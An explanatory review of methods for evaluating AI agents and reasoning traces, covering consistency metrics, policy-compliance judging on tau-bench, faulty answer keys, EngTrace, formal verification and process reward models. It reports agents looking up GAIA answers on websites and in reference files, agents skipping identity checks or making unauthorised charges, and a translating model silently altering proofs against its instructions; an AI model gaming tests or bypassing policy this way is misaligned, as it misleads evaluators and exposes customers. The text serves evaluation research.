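These scores measure a model together with its scaffold, the program that prompts the model, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on the two easier levels of GAIA. Changing only the scaffold shifted one model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark, so the models might rank differently with another scaffold.

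### Repeating the outcome

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent keeps succeeding or keeps failing when it repeats a task. For T tasks, where p_t is the share of successful runs on task t, it is

outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ (2p_t − 1)²

With five runs, a task contributes 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that always solves the same three of five tasks scores 1. An agent that solves each of the five tasks in three of five runs has the same accuracy, 60%, but scores 0.04.

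A model that fails consistently can score as high for consistency as one that succeeds consistently. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash both score 0.84, although one solves 13% of the tasks and the other 79%. For someone who needs an agent to succeed every time, pass^k is more informative because it counts only successes.

The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.20 with five runs per task and 0.33 with three, because fewer runs are more likely to all agree by chance. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an outcome consistency of 0.829, which again fits three runs per task, with all three agreeing on 21 tasks and splitting two to one on five. The same model scored 0.60 on GAIA.

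Rabanser and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero where they could, which removes the deliberate randomness in choosing tokens. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran with their defaults. Differences in consistency between reasoning models and the others may therefore be partly due to temperature settings.

### Repeating the path

Two further measures compare the actions themselves. The first looks at how often each kind of action occurs in a run and ignores the order. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two runs have the same mix of actions and 1 if they have no kind of action in common. If p_a and q_a are the shares of action a in the two runs and m_a is their average,

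JSD = ½ Σ p_a log₂(p_a / m_a) + ½ Σ q_a log₂(q_a / m_a)

consistency of kinds = 1 − average JSD over all pairs of runs

The second measure counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one list of actions into the other, and divides by the length of the longer list:

consistency of order = 1 − average of (edits / length of the longer list) over all pairs of runs

Suppose an agent has to change a customer's flight. It should check the customer's identity, look up the booking, search for flights and then change the booking, though it could do the lookup and the search in either order.

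| First run | Second run | Kinds | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| check, look up, search, change | check, search, look up, change | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| check, look up, search, change | look up, search, change | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| look up, search, change | look up, search, change | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The harmless swap in the first row takes two edits out of four, so the order score drops to 0.50. Leaving out the identity check takes only one edit, so it lowers the score less. An agent that leaves out the check every time gets perfect scores on both measures, because path consistency measures whether the steps are the same, not whether they are valid.

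The 15 models' scores, averaged over GAIA and τ-bench, ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for repeating the same kinds of action and from 0.58 to 0.78 for repeating their order. Every model was more consistent in the kinds of action it took than in their order. Rabanser and colleagues take this as a sign that agents' planning is unstable.

By definition, the score for kinds can't be lower than the score for order. If a quarter of the actions need editing to turn one list into the other, the two mixes of actions can differ by at most a quarter, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is never larger than that difference. Only the size of the gap, 0.09 to 0.19 in these averages, is a finding about agents, and part of it may come from harmless swaps.

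Paths varied more on GAIA than on τ-bench. GPT-5.5's consistency scores on GAIA were 0.71 for the kinds of action taken and 0.53 for their order, compared with 0.88 and 0.82 on τ-bench. An open-ended web search can be done in many valid ways, so lower consistency there doesn't necessarily mean worse work. The researchers suggest leaving path consistency out of the overall score where flexibility is useful.

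### Correct end states reached by breaking procedure

A check of the final database can fail to detect that an agent took a forbidden step or skipped a required one. Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. No harm results because the caller is the right person, but someone who guessed a reference could exploit the same shortcut.

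A rule-based check can find this kind of omission if the evaluator knows which tool calls the task requires. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, gives two measures. Recall is the share of required calls that the agent made correctly, and precision is the share of the agent's calls that were correct. If the agent makes three of four required calls and nothing else, its recall is 75% and its precision is 100%. If it makes all four and adds an unrequested refund, its recall is 100% and its precision is 80%. A harmless extra search would lower precision just as much as the refund. Neither measure shows whether the identity check came before the booking change.

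Rabanser and colleagues instead used GPT-4o as a judge. It read the record of each run with a list of rules, and had to decide whether the agent broke each rule, quote the evidence and rate the severity. The τ-bench rules cover identity checks, unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, other customers' data and giving in to pressure to bend a policy. The instructions also list exceptions. For example, carrying out a cancellation that the customer confirmed isn't an unauthorised change.

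Compliance is the share of runs without a violation. On τ-bench it was 0.936 for GPT-5.5, 0.949 for GPT-5.2 and 0.359 for Claude 3 Haiku. Out of 78 runs, 5, 4 and 50 respectively had violations. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models.

These totals don't show how many violations occurred in runs that reached the required end state. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 62 runs and failed in 16, so all five of its violations could have occurred in either group. If runs with violations counted as failures, GPT-5.5's accuracy would be between 73% and 79%. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in 16 runs, and its accuracy would be between 0% and 21%. The researchers list the reliance on a model judge as a limitation and leave human validation to future work.

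A judge is also likely to miss a shortcut that its rules don't mention. While auditing the GAIA scaffold, the Princeton team found many cases of an agent going straight to a website that hosts the benchmark's answers. The reference answers were also in a file the agent could open, and some file paths revealed the benchmark's name. A copied answer gets full credit when a program only checks for a match. The team closed these routes before producing the final results. The GAIA rules printed in the paper cover personal data, factual accuracy and unsafe code, and none forbids looking up the answer.

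### Faulty answer keys in τ-bench

Some of the 24 excluded τ-bench tasks have wrong values in their answer keys, such as incorrect passenger details. Others are ambiguous or ask for flights on dates that have passed. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the checked tasks, the key in the worst cases contradicts the airline's policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. An agent can then pass only by breaking the policy.

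In an earlier round of the study, 13 models averaged 44% accuracy on all 50 tasks, as listed on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the original version, and 62% on the 26 checked ones. This implies that agents got credit in only about a quarter of their runs on the faulty tasks. Some of those tasks may also be harder, so the faulty answer keys may not account for the whole difference.

The faulty tasks also reversed the order of two OpenAI models. On all 50 tasks, GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting scored 51.6% (Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*) and the older o1 scored 49.6% (Princeton University's *Agent* page for o1). On the checked tasks, o1 led 72.3% to 67.7%. That lead is only six successes out of 130 runs, so neither order is firmly established.

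Calibration, which measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, averaged 0.54 on all the tasks and improved to 0.68 on the checked ones. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Prompt robustness hardly changed, averaging 0.89 on all the tasks and 0.91 on the checked ones, probably because a faulty key lowers accuracy on both the original and the reworded requests.

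## EngTrace: checking steps by recomputing them

When a model writes out a calculation, a program can often check it by reading the numbers in the step, repeating the calculation and comparing the results. This doesn't require a reference solution or another model to grade the step.

### A slip that the final answer hides

Suppose a model has to find the stress in a steel rod to the nearest megapascal. The rod is 12.000 mm across and carries a load of 5,000 newtons, and the stress is the load divided by the cross-sectional area.

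| Step as written | Recomputed from the written numbers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Area = π × 6.000² = 113.01 mm² | 113.10 | wrong |
| Stress = 5,000 / 113.01 = 44.24 MPa | 44.24 | right |
| Answer: 44 MPa | 44 | right |

The model swapped two digits in the area. The correct stress is 44.21 MPa, which also rounds to 44, so the final answer is still right. The program flags only the first step because it checks each step using the numbers that step started with, as Sinha and colleagues do.

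The program has to allow for rounding. Rounding the recomputed value to as many digits as the model wrote works better than accepting any value within a fixed percentage. A tolerance of 0.1% would miss the slip in the area, which is off by only 0.08%, and would reject 2/3 = 0.67, which is off by 0.5% but correctly rounded.

The inputs may be rounded too. If a model writes 2.1 × 3.7 = 7.79, the written numbers give 7.77, but the model may have used more exact values, such as 2.104 and 3.702, whose product rounds to 7.79. A program that allows for this rounding doesn't flag the step.

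### Problems with known intermediate results

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) combines this arithmetic check with a search for intermediate results that a correct solution should contain. The benchmark first appeared online in November 2025, and a later revision tests models from 2026.

EngTrace has 150 templates, 30 each for chemical, civil, electrical, industrial and mechanical engineering. A template is a short program that picks realistic values, computes every quantity, and writes both the problem and a reference solution. Each template supplies 15 problems, 2,250 in total. In 92 of the templates, the method varies between problems as well as the numbers. For example, one template asks how long a set of pumps will run on average before the system fails, and the calculation depends on whether one failed pump is enough to stop the system.

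An error in a template would affect all 15 of its problems, much as the faulty answer keys in τ-bench affected every run of a task. Three experts therefore reviewed each template and solved one of its problems by hand before seeing the solution. In the first round, 22 of the 150 templates were rejected by at least one expert, and the researchers revised them until all three approved. Model judges were a weaker safeguard, since 15 of the 147 templates they had passed were rejected by at least two of the three experts.

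### Matching milestones

EngTrace's milestones are the values that the reference solution calculates and states but the problem doesn't give. In the rod example, they would be the area and the stress. A program counts a milestone as reached if its value appears anywhere in the response, within 0.5% and in any common unit. Milestone coverage is the fraction of milestones reached.

Coverage measures how much of the expected solution appears in a response, not whether the arithmetic is exact. The mistaken area of 113.01 would count as reached, and so would an unrelated number that happened to have the right value. To estimate how often such chance matches occur, Gull and colleagues compared wrong answers with the milestones of a different problem from the same template. At most 18% of those milestones matched for any model.

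If the program can't find a milestone in a response, a model judge, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, receives the milestone's name and correct value. The judge labels the milestone as reached in another form, unnecessary or missed. Only "reached" earns credit, because the judge too often labeled missing values unnecessary. It did so for 22 of the 88 false values that the researchers tested, none of which appeared in the responses.

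This rule penalises valid alternative methods. One problem gives a fluid's velocity as u = −xy and v = x² − 2y², and asks for the vorticity (a measure of local rotation) at a point where x = 1.3. The reference solution calculates ∂v/∂x = 2.6 and ∂u/∂y = −1.3, then subtracts the second from the first to get 3.9. One model first simplified the expression to 3x, then got 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. Its reasoning and answer were correct, but it stated only one of the three milestones, so its coverage was 1/3. Experts reviewed a sample of milestones that the judge had called missing, and about a third of their verdicts were that the response didn't need the milestone.

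### Similar answers, different derivations

Eleven models each answered every problem once, without tools and with reasoning switched on where the service offered it. The table shows six. The final-answer score gives half credit for a partly correct answer, and the last column counts the calculations that the program could read.

| Model | Final-answer score (%) | Templates with all 15 problems right (%) | Milestone coverage (%) | Correct answers with an arithmetic flag (%) | Calculations read per response |
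|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8 | 90.0 | 89.9 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7 | 86.7 | 92.2 | 14.3 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 91.2 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9 | 72.0 | 89.2 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 89.9 | 51.3 | 89.2 | 23.2 | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8 | 31.3 | 81.2 | 14.7 | 3.8 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 have almost the same final-answer score, but the program flagged a calculation in 0.6% of DeepSeek's correct answers and 14.3% of Claude's. Claude wrote about 60% more calculations that the program could read, but that difference is too small to explain a rate over 20 times as high. The program reads only the response, not the separate reasoning text that some models produce first, so a low rate doesn't show that the reasoning text was free of errors.

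The models differ much less in milestone coverage. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-235B have the same coverage, although their final-answer scores are seven points apart. Claude's small lead over DeepSeek seems to come from following the reference route more closely. If milestones that the judge called unnecessary don't count, Claude and DeepSeek both reach about 98%.

Coverage is more informative about wrong answers, which often follow a mostly sound derivation. For the four models with the lowest final-answer scores, wrong answers contained 46% to 59% of the milestones. Three experts also classified each of 137 wrong answers from four models. Nearly two thirds of their verdicts were calculation errors, and 28% were a wrong setup, a wrong formula or an invented fact.

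Reasoning before answering can improve both the answer and the written steps. On a subset of 450 problems, it raised the accuracy of the larger model GPT-5.4 from 95.1% to 99.7% and cut the share of its correct answers that had a flag from 11.7% to 2.7%. Giving Claude Sonnet 5 a Python interpreter helped less. Claude used it on 66% of the problems, but its flag rate fell only from 13.6% to 12.8%.

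Gull and colleagues also tested the effect of paraphrasing by rewording 275 problems without changing any numbers. No model's final-answer score changed significantly, and milestone coverage moved by at most 2.3 points, though these averages can hide changes on individual problems. The researchers were unusually careful to keep the problems equivalent, and experts rejected 39 rewordings that had passed a program's checks, mostly because a lost or altered qualifier changed the physics or the question.

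### Flawed steps that both checks miss

An arithmetic flag usually points to a real mistake. An expert gave a verdict on 189 flags and confirmed 171 of them, or 90%.

To find out how many mistakes the program misses, Gull and colleagues had three experts label every step in 300 responses from five other models. The responses with correct final answers contained 178 flawed steps. The researchers looked for these with the arithmetic check and then a judged check, in which MiMo-V2.5-Pro reads the steps not already flagged. Together, the checks found only 36% of them.

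That figure is based on an earlier set of arithmetic flags, and the current program finds 43% by itself. Adding the judge probably wouldn't bring the total above half, since it raised only 15 flags inside correct answers and seven of those were right. Process reward models, which learn to score steps, didn't solve the problem either. About three quarters of the best one's flags inside correct answers were false.

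The checks probably missed so much because the program can only recompute calculations that it can parse. A step such as "Substituting the values gives 113.01" contains no calculation to recompute, and the program also skips expressions that contain symbols instead of numbers. Wrong formulas can't explain the misses, because 175 of the 178 flawed steps were calculation slips. Valid alternative routes can't explain them either, since they lower milestone coverage but don't prevent the arithmetic check from catching a slip.

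The program's allowance for rounded inputs also seems to make it miss many real errors. When the researchers used only the displayed digits, it found 65% of the flawed steps in responses with correct answers instead of 43%, but the share of its flags that were right fell from 82% to 58%. Those false alarms might be acceptable when choosing responses to review by hand, but they would distort a score that compares models.

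Recomputing a step also doesn't catch a wrong formula. If the model in the rod example had used the diameter instead of the radius, it would have written π × 12.000² = 452.39. The program would pass this step because the arithmetic is correct, but the final answer would be wrong and both milestones would be missing.

A misstated formula is harder to detect if the numbers follow the correct one. The hydraulic radius of a channel is the area of the flow divided by the length of the channel's edge that touches the water, or A/P. The researchers altered one response to read "R = P / A = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m", where 6.48 is the area and 7.5 is the length. The formula is inverted, but the calculation, the milestones and the final answer are all correct. The researchers planted 60 errors of this type. The programs caught none, and the judged check caught 19. Such errors appear to be rare in practice,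 since at least 175 of the 178 flawed steps were calculation slips.

### Translating steps into a formal language

A stricter check tests whether each claim follows from earlier ones, even when the step contains no arithmetic. To do this, a model has to translate the step into a language with exact rules. *Safe* (2025) uses Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every part follows from its rules. If a step transforms an inequality, the original inequality is the assumption and the new one is the claim to prove. *VeriCoT* (2025) translates steps into logical formulas and uses a solver to test whether they follow. It labels a step "ungrounded" if it can't find enough support in the context.

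A step that fails such a test isn't necessarily wrong. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver that assumes a step's premises are true and its conclusion is false. If that leads to a contradiction, the step is valid. On ProntoQA, a set of deduction puzzles, Gemini 2.5 gave the right answer 99% of the time, but 64% of its steps failed. GPT-5-nano was right every time, and only 11% of its steps failed. The failed steps include some that the solver can neither prove nor refute and others that were translated incorrectly. The difference between the models could therefore lie in their reasoning or in how easily their steps translate.

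*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) combines formal checks with a model judge. A model first lists the problem's facts and constraints without seeing the trace, so that it doesn't leave out a constraint because the trace violates it. It then rewrites the trace as a series of calculations, assumptions and deductions, each with a list of the earlier steps it uses. A program recomputes the calculations it can run and checks that no step relies on a later one. The judge handles the deductions and anything else the program can't check.

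On school math solutions in which people had marked the errors, the system accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. The share of calculation checks the program can handle depends on the subject. It handled 80.7% on AIME competition problems but 2.8% on stories about family relationships, where the system relied almost entirely on the judge.

Zhong and colleagues also give the detected errors to a model so that it can repair its solution. With this feedback, a Qwen3 reasoning model solved 90% of the AIME problems. When a judge replaced the program's checks, the model solved 83.3%. There were only 30 problems, so the difference is two answers.

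All these methods can fail at the translation stage, and some failures hide the errors that the check should find. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates students' linear algebra proofs into Lean. Experts found that the system had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%).

In 12 cases, the system silently corrected a small mistake in a student's proof. For instance, a student might leave out a transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and so multiply two matrices whose sizes don't fit. Lean can't process that statement, so the translating model kept revising it until Lean accepted it, even though the model's instructions were to preserve the student's meaning when it was wrong. A model's trace could contain the same kind of mistake.

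The system also rejected 4% of the correct steps that it had translated faithfully. Some used an unusual method that the system couldn't prove, and others didn't state the type or size of a new variable, which a human reader would have inferred. These rejections add up over a proof, and the system reported an error in 11 of 56 fully correct proofs.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) uses several tests to check whether a Lean statement means the same as the original, because no single test is enough. One model compares the two directly. Another translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing the explanatory comments. In the transpose example, this English version would mention a transpose that the student never wrote.

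## ProcessBench and GRACE: locating wrong steps with human labels

Recomputing a step works only if the step contains a calculation, and translating it into a formal language can change its meaning. People can judge any step they understand, so researchers use human labels to train automatic checkers and to measure how often those checkers are right.

### PRM800K and process reward models

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps of solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written for MATH problems. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Each label is positive, negative or neutral, and neutral steps are technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. The labels stop at the first wrong step. The researchers mainly showed labellers solutions that looked convincing but had a wrong final answer, to make the most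 of their time.

A process reward model is a language model trained on such labels to predict, at the end of each step, whether the step is correct. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the human label. Lightman and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so steps with 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40 give 0.37. Multiplying also lowers the scores of longer solutions. A solution with ten steps at 0.97 each gets 0.74, slightly less than a three-step solution with a doubtful step (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.80 = 0.75).

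The researchers tested their model by having it pick one solution per problem from a large pool. On 500 held-out MATH problems, 78.2% of its picks had the right final answer. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, 72.9% of its picks were right, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on whether final answers were right and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. Step scores therefore help to find right answers, but this test doesn't show whether the low scores fall on the steps that are wrong.

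### Labelling a step by its continuations

A cheaper way to label a step is to let a model continue from it several times and count how many continuations reach the known answer. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) names Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM as examples of this method. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual labels for K continuations:

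soft label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / K

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

OmegaPRM uses binary search to find the first wrong step. It tests a step in the middle and continues in the earlier or later half depending on the result, so a 16-step solution needs about four tests instead of 16.

The label measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from a partial solution, not whether the latest step is sound. In the steel rod example, the wrong area of 113.01 would get a perfect label, because any competent continuation still rounds to the right answer of 44. On a hard problem, a sound step can get a bad label because the model rarely completes the rest correctly. If each continuation from a step has a 10% chance of succeeding, all eight will fail in 0.9⁸, or 43%, of cases. The step then has a 43% chance of getting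 a hard label of 0 even if it is sound, and a 57% chance of getting a 1 even if it is wrong.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team ran into this problem using eight continuations per step. The team tried requiring more successes before calling a step correct, but the resulting models were worse at picking solutions and finding errors. A stricter threshold probably rejects more wrong steps that lead to the right answer by luck, but also more correct steps in hard problems.

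### ProcessBench and its F1 score

Members of the same team built *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test with human labels that measures whether checkers can locate the wrong step in a solution. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. Of these, 400 are for GSM8K's school problems and 1,000 each are for problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which go up to olympiad level. Models split their solutions into steps very differently, so another model first redrew the paragraph breaks to make the steps more uniform.

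Three people with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first wrong step in each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more people joined until three agreed. The researchers dropped the solutions on which no three people agreed, about 30% of the total. The first three labellers agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that were kept. The labellers could consult reference solutions because many hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves.

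A checker has to name the first wrong step or say that there is none. One solution in the benchmark looks for a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. It correctly reduces 568° to 208° and then states that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). This is the first wrong step, because the right side should have a minus sign. The next step correctly replaces cos(−28°) with cos 28°, but it leads to 28 instead of 152. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error because people can reasonably disagree about whether such later steps are correct.

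The benchmark's score combines two accuracies:

F1 = 2 × A_faulty × A_correct / (A_faulty + A_correct)

A_faulty is the share of faulty solutions in which the checker correctly identifies the first wrong step, and A_correct is the share of correct solutions that it accepts in full. Process reward models output scores, so the evaluator needs a threshold to turn them into a choice of step. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes flagging each step that scores below the threshold and counting the first flagged step as the checker's answer.

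Suppose a test has five faulty and five correct solutions. A checker identifies the first wrong step in two of the faulty solutions, names a later step in two and approves the fifth. It accepts four of the correct solutions. Its accuracy is 40% on the faulty solutions and 80% on the correct ones, so its F1 is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / 1.2, or 53%. The checker flagged four of the five faulty solutions, but only the two where it found the first wrong step count as correct. A checker that approves everything has accuracies of 0% and 100% and an F1 of 0.

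Two checkers can have nearly the same F1 but make different kinds of mistakes. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) reports accuracy on incorrect and correct solutions separately for several models on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. DeepSeek-V3.2 located 80.7% of the errors and accepted 79.3% of the correct solutions, while Llama-3.3-70B located 68.6% and accepted 94.3%. These give F1 scores of 80.0 and 79.4. Someone who wants to catch errors would prefer DeepSeek-V3.2, but someone who has to check every flagged solution might prefer Llama-3.3-70B because it flags fewer correct ones.

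### Wrong steps behind right answers

Zheng and colleagues picked equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Among those with right answers, labellers found a wrong step in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. These percentages are for open models from 2024, and the solutions that labellers couldn't agree on might have changed them. But the increase from GSM8K to Omni-MATH is large and appeared for every model that wrote solutions. A right answer is therefore much weaker evidence of sound steps on hard problems than on easy ones.

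Such cases also show what models learn from the continuation method. The Qwen team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model once on Math-Shepherd's labels and once on PRM800K. The published accuracies on the MATH part of ProcessBench imply that the two versions locate the first error at the following rates.

| Training labels | Wrong final answer (500 solutions) | Right final answer (94 solutions) |
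|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 20.6% | 9.6% |
| People (PRM800K) | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The model trained on continuations was half as likely to find an error when the final answer was right as when it was wrong. For the model trained on human labels, the final answer made almost no difference. One would expect this difference if continuation labels partly train a model to predict the final answer.

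### Trained scorers and general models

The table shows F1 scores for some of the checkers Zheng and colleagues tested in 2024. The last three are process reward models with 7 billion parameters. The others are general models prompted to find the first wrong step.

| Checker | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
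| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that existing process reward models usually do worse than the best general models. Part of that gap is due to size, and the open general models also benefited from a majority vote over eight answers. Among models with 7 billion parameters, process reward models do better. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had an average F1 of 19.9 when prompted as a checker, and training it on PRM800K raised this to 56.5. The top two models, QwQ and o1-mini, both reason at length before answering, which a process reward model of this kind can't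 do because it scores all the steps in a single pass.

Zhang and colleagues compared the sources of labels more directly by training the same 7B model on each. They scored the resulting models on ProcessBench and on the older test of picking one solution out of eight, where they averaged the scores over seven sets of problems.

| Training labels | Examples | Right answers when picking from eight (%) | ProcessBench F1 | F1 on GSM8K only | F1 on Omni-MATH only |
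|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

The labels rank in opposite order on the two tests. The differences in the third column are small, and choosing the most common answer scored 66.2%, higher than all three. A model can pick solutions well by predicting which final answer is right. Four of the process reward models the team examined gave their lowest score to the final step in over 40% of the solutions they picked. On ProcessBench, human labels scored ten points higher than the next best with less than a third of the data, although continuations worked best on the easy GSM8K problems, where solutions with a right answer seldom contain a wrong step.

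The Qwen team then kept only the examples in which the continuations and a model judge placed the error at the same step, which was about 40% of the data. The filtered labels worked about as well as the judge's labels on the full set. With more data and the same filter, the team's 7B model reached an F1 of 73.5 and its 72B model reached 78.3. The larger model also located about 66% of the 521 errors in solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 14% for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B.

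### Newer scores and harder tests

Published ProcessBench scores for trained scorers have hardly risen since then. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) reports 75.8 for a 14B model, and the best score in its comparison is still o1-mini's 87.9 from 2024. The comparison includes no recent general models, so it can't show how well the best current checkers would do. Automatic labels also remain a weak substitute for human ones. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained on pseudo-labels had a very low F1, and the best overall result came from the Qwen team's scorer, with its much larger set of labelled steps.

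Most process reward models score a step using only that step and the ones before it, so they can mark an exploratory detour as an error. This problem matters more as models reason at greater length. GPRM addresses it by also using the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. In the researchers' analysis, a version without the later steps named the wrong step in 37.6% of cases, and adding them cut this to 15.7%. Although the 14B model was trained on mathematics, it also located 54% of the first mistakes in agents' traces, compared with 28% for GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt.

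Newer general models are more likely to have scores on Hard2Verify, which uses harder problems than ProcessBench. For example, a table in the survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) gives scores for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Hard2Verify but not on ProcessBench. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Labelling all 1,860 steps took over 500 hours. The labels are also stricter than ProcessBench's, because a step fails if it rests on an earlier mistake or uses a result without justifying it.

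GPT-5 scored 69.7 at naming the first error, the open model gpt-oss-120b 60.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5. The Qwen team's 72B scorer fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Llama's score of 2.5 and its average accuracy of 49.4% together imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct solutions and located about 1% of the errors. GPT-5 was much better at telling whether a solution contained any error, with an F1 of 89.5, than at locating the first one. The three models that wrote the solutions were also among the checkers, so some of these results involve models checking their own solutions.

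A first-error label can miss the most serious error in a proof. If step 2 has a slip in notation and step 7 has an invalid argument, the label records only the slip. For this reason, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts read every proof to the end and separate fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. Their test has 888 proofs written by models for university-level problems, and a checker has to give both the correct verdict and a correct reason for it.

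The best checker, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1, and GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 64.9. Most models were too lenient. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 93.8% of the valid proofs but properly rejected only 35.0% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but in about a quarter of those cases its explanation didn't match the experts' analysis. Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which a checking model had wavered, so typical proofs are probably easier to check. Newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra may also do better.

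Some of this leniency seems to arise before the checker examines a step. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured a model's internal activations just before each paragraph of its written check. They computed the average difference in activations between paragraphs that rightly rejected a wrong step and paragraphs that wrongly approved one, then added that difference while the model checked new solutions. In one case, Qwen3-8B had approved a step that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 by repeating the mistake. With the change, it recalculated and got x + 59. With the change applied everywhere, the model caught more errors but also rejected more correct solutions. The written check may therefore partly justify a verdict the model was already likely to give, in which case the verdict doesn't fully depend on the check.

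### GRACE and steps supported by a document

*LSR-Ben* (2026) extends step labels to science and logic, with a reason for each error. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) extends them to reasoning over supplied documents, where, unlike in mathematics, a true statement can still be a bad step if the documents don't support it.

A step in GRACE is supported if every claim it introduces is stated in the documents or follows logically from them. Pham and colleagues call this "context faithfulness", which is unrelated to faithfulness in the sense of step dependence.

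The questions come from four existing datasets. MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA require a model to connect facts from several Wikipedia passages. ReClor and LogiQA contain logic questions from exams. Many of the exam questions ask about hypothetical facts that aren't in the passage, so a filter removed 65% of the ReClor questions and 52% of the LogiQA ones. Ten models then wrote about 160,000 traces, with instructions to cite the documents and add no outside information.

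The researchers derived the error types from the traces instead of choosing them in advance. A model described over 30,000 faulty steps in its own words, a program grouped similar descriptions, and people merged the groups into eight types. Repeating the procedure with a model from another developer produced the same eight types. The examples below are shortened from those Pham and colleagues published.

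| Error type | What the document states | What the step claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed reasoning | A group must be united to have influence | Being unable to unite is necessary for influence |
| Wrong argument reading | An alliance fought against Napoleon | Napoleon belonged to the alliance |
| Rule violation | Berto does not go to Canada | Berto goes to Canada |
| Overreaching claim | Almost all advances in genetics raise ethical dilemmas | Every advance does |
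| Groundedness violation | Nothing about where a film director died | The director died in Rome |
| Contradiction | The French won the Battle of Borodino | The Russians won |
| Confusion | The Netherlands and Finland have different words for a type of college | Both use the Dutch word |
| Evidence neglect | When the Circus Maximus was built | The documents don't mention it |

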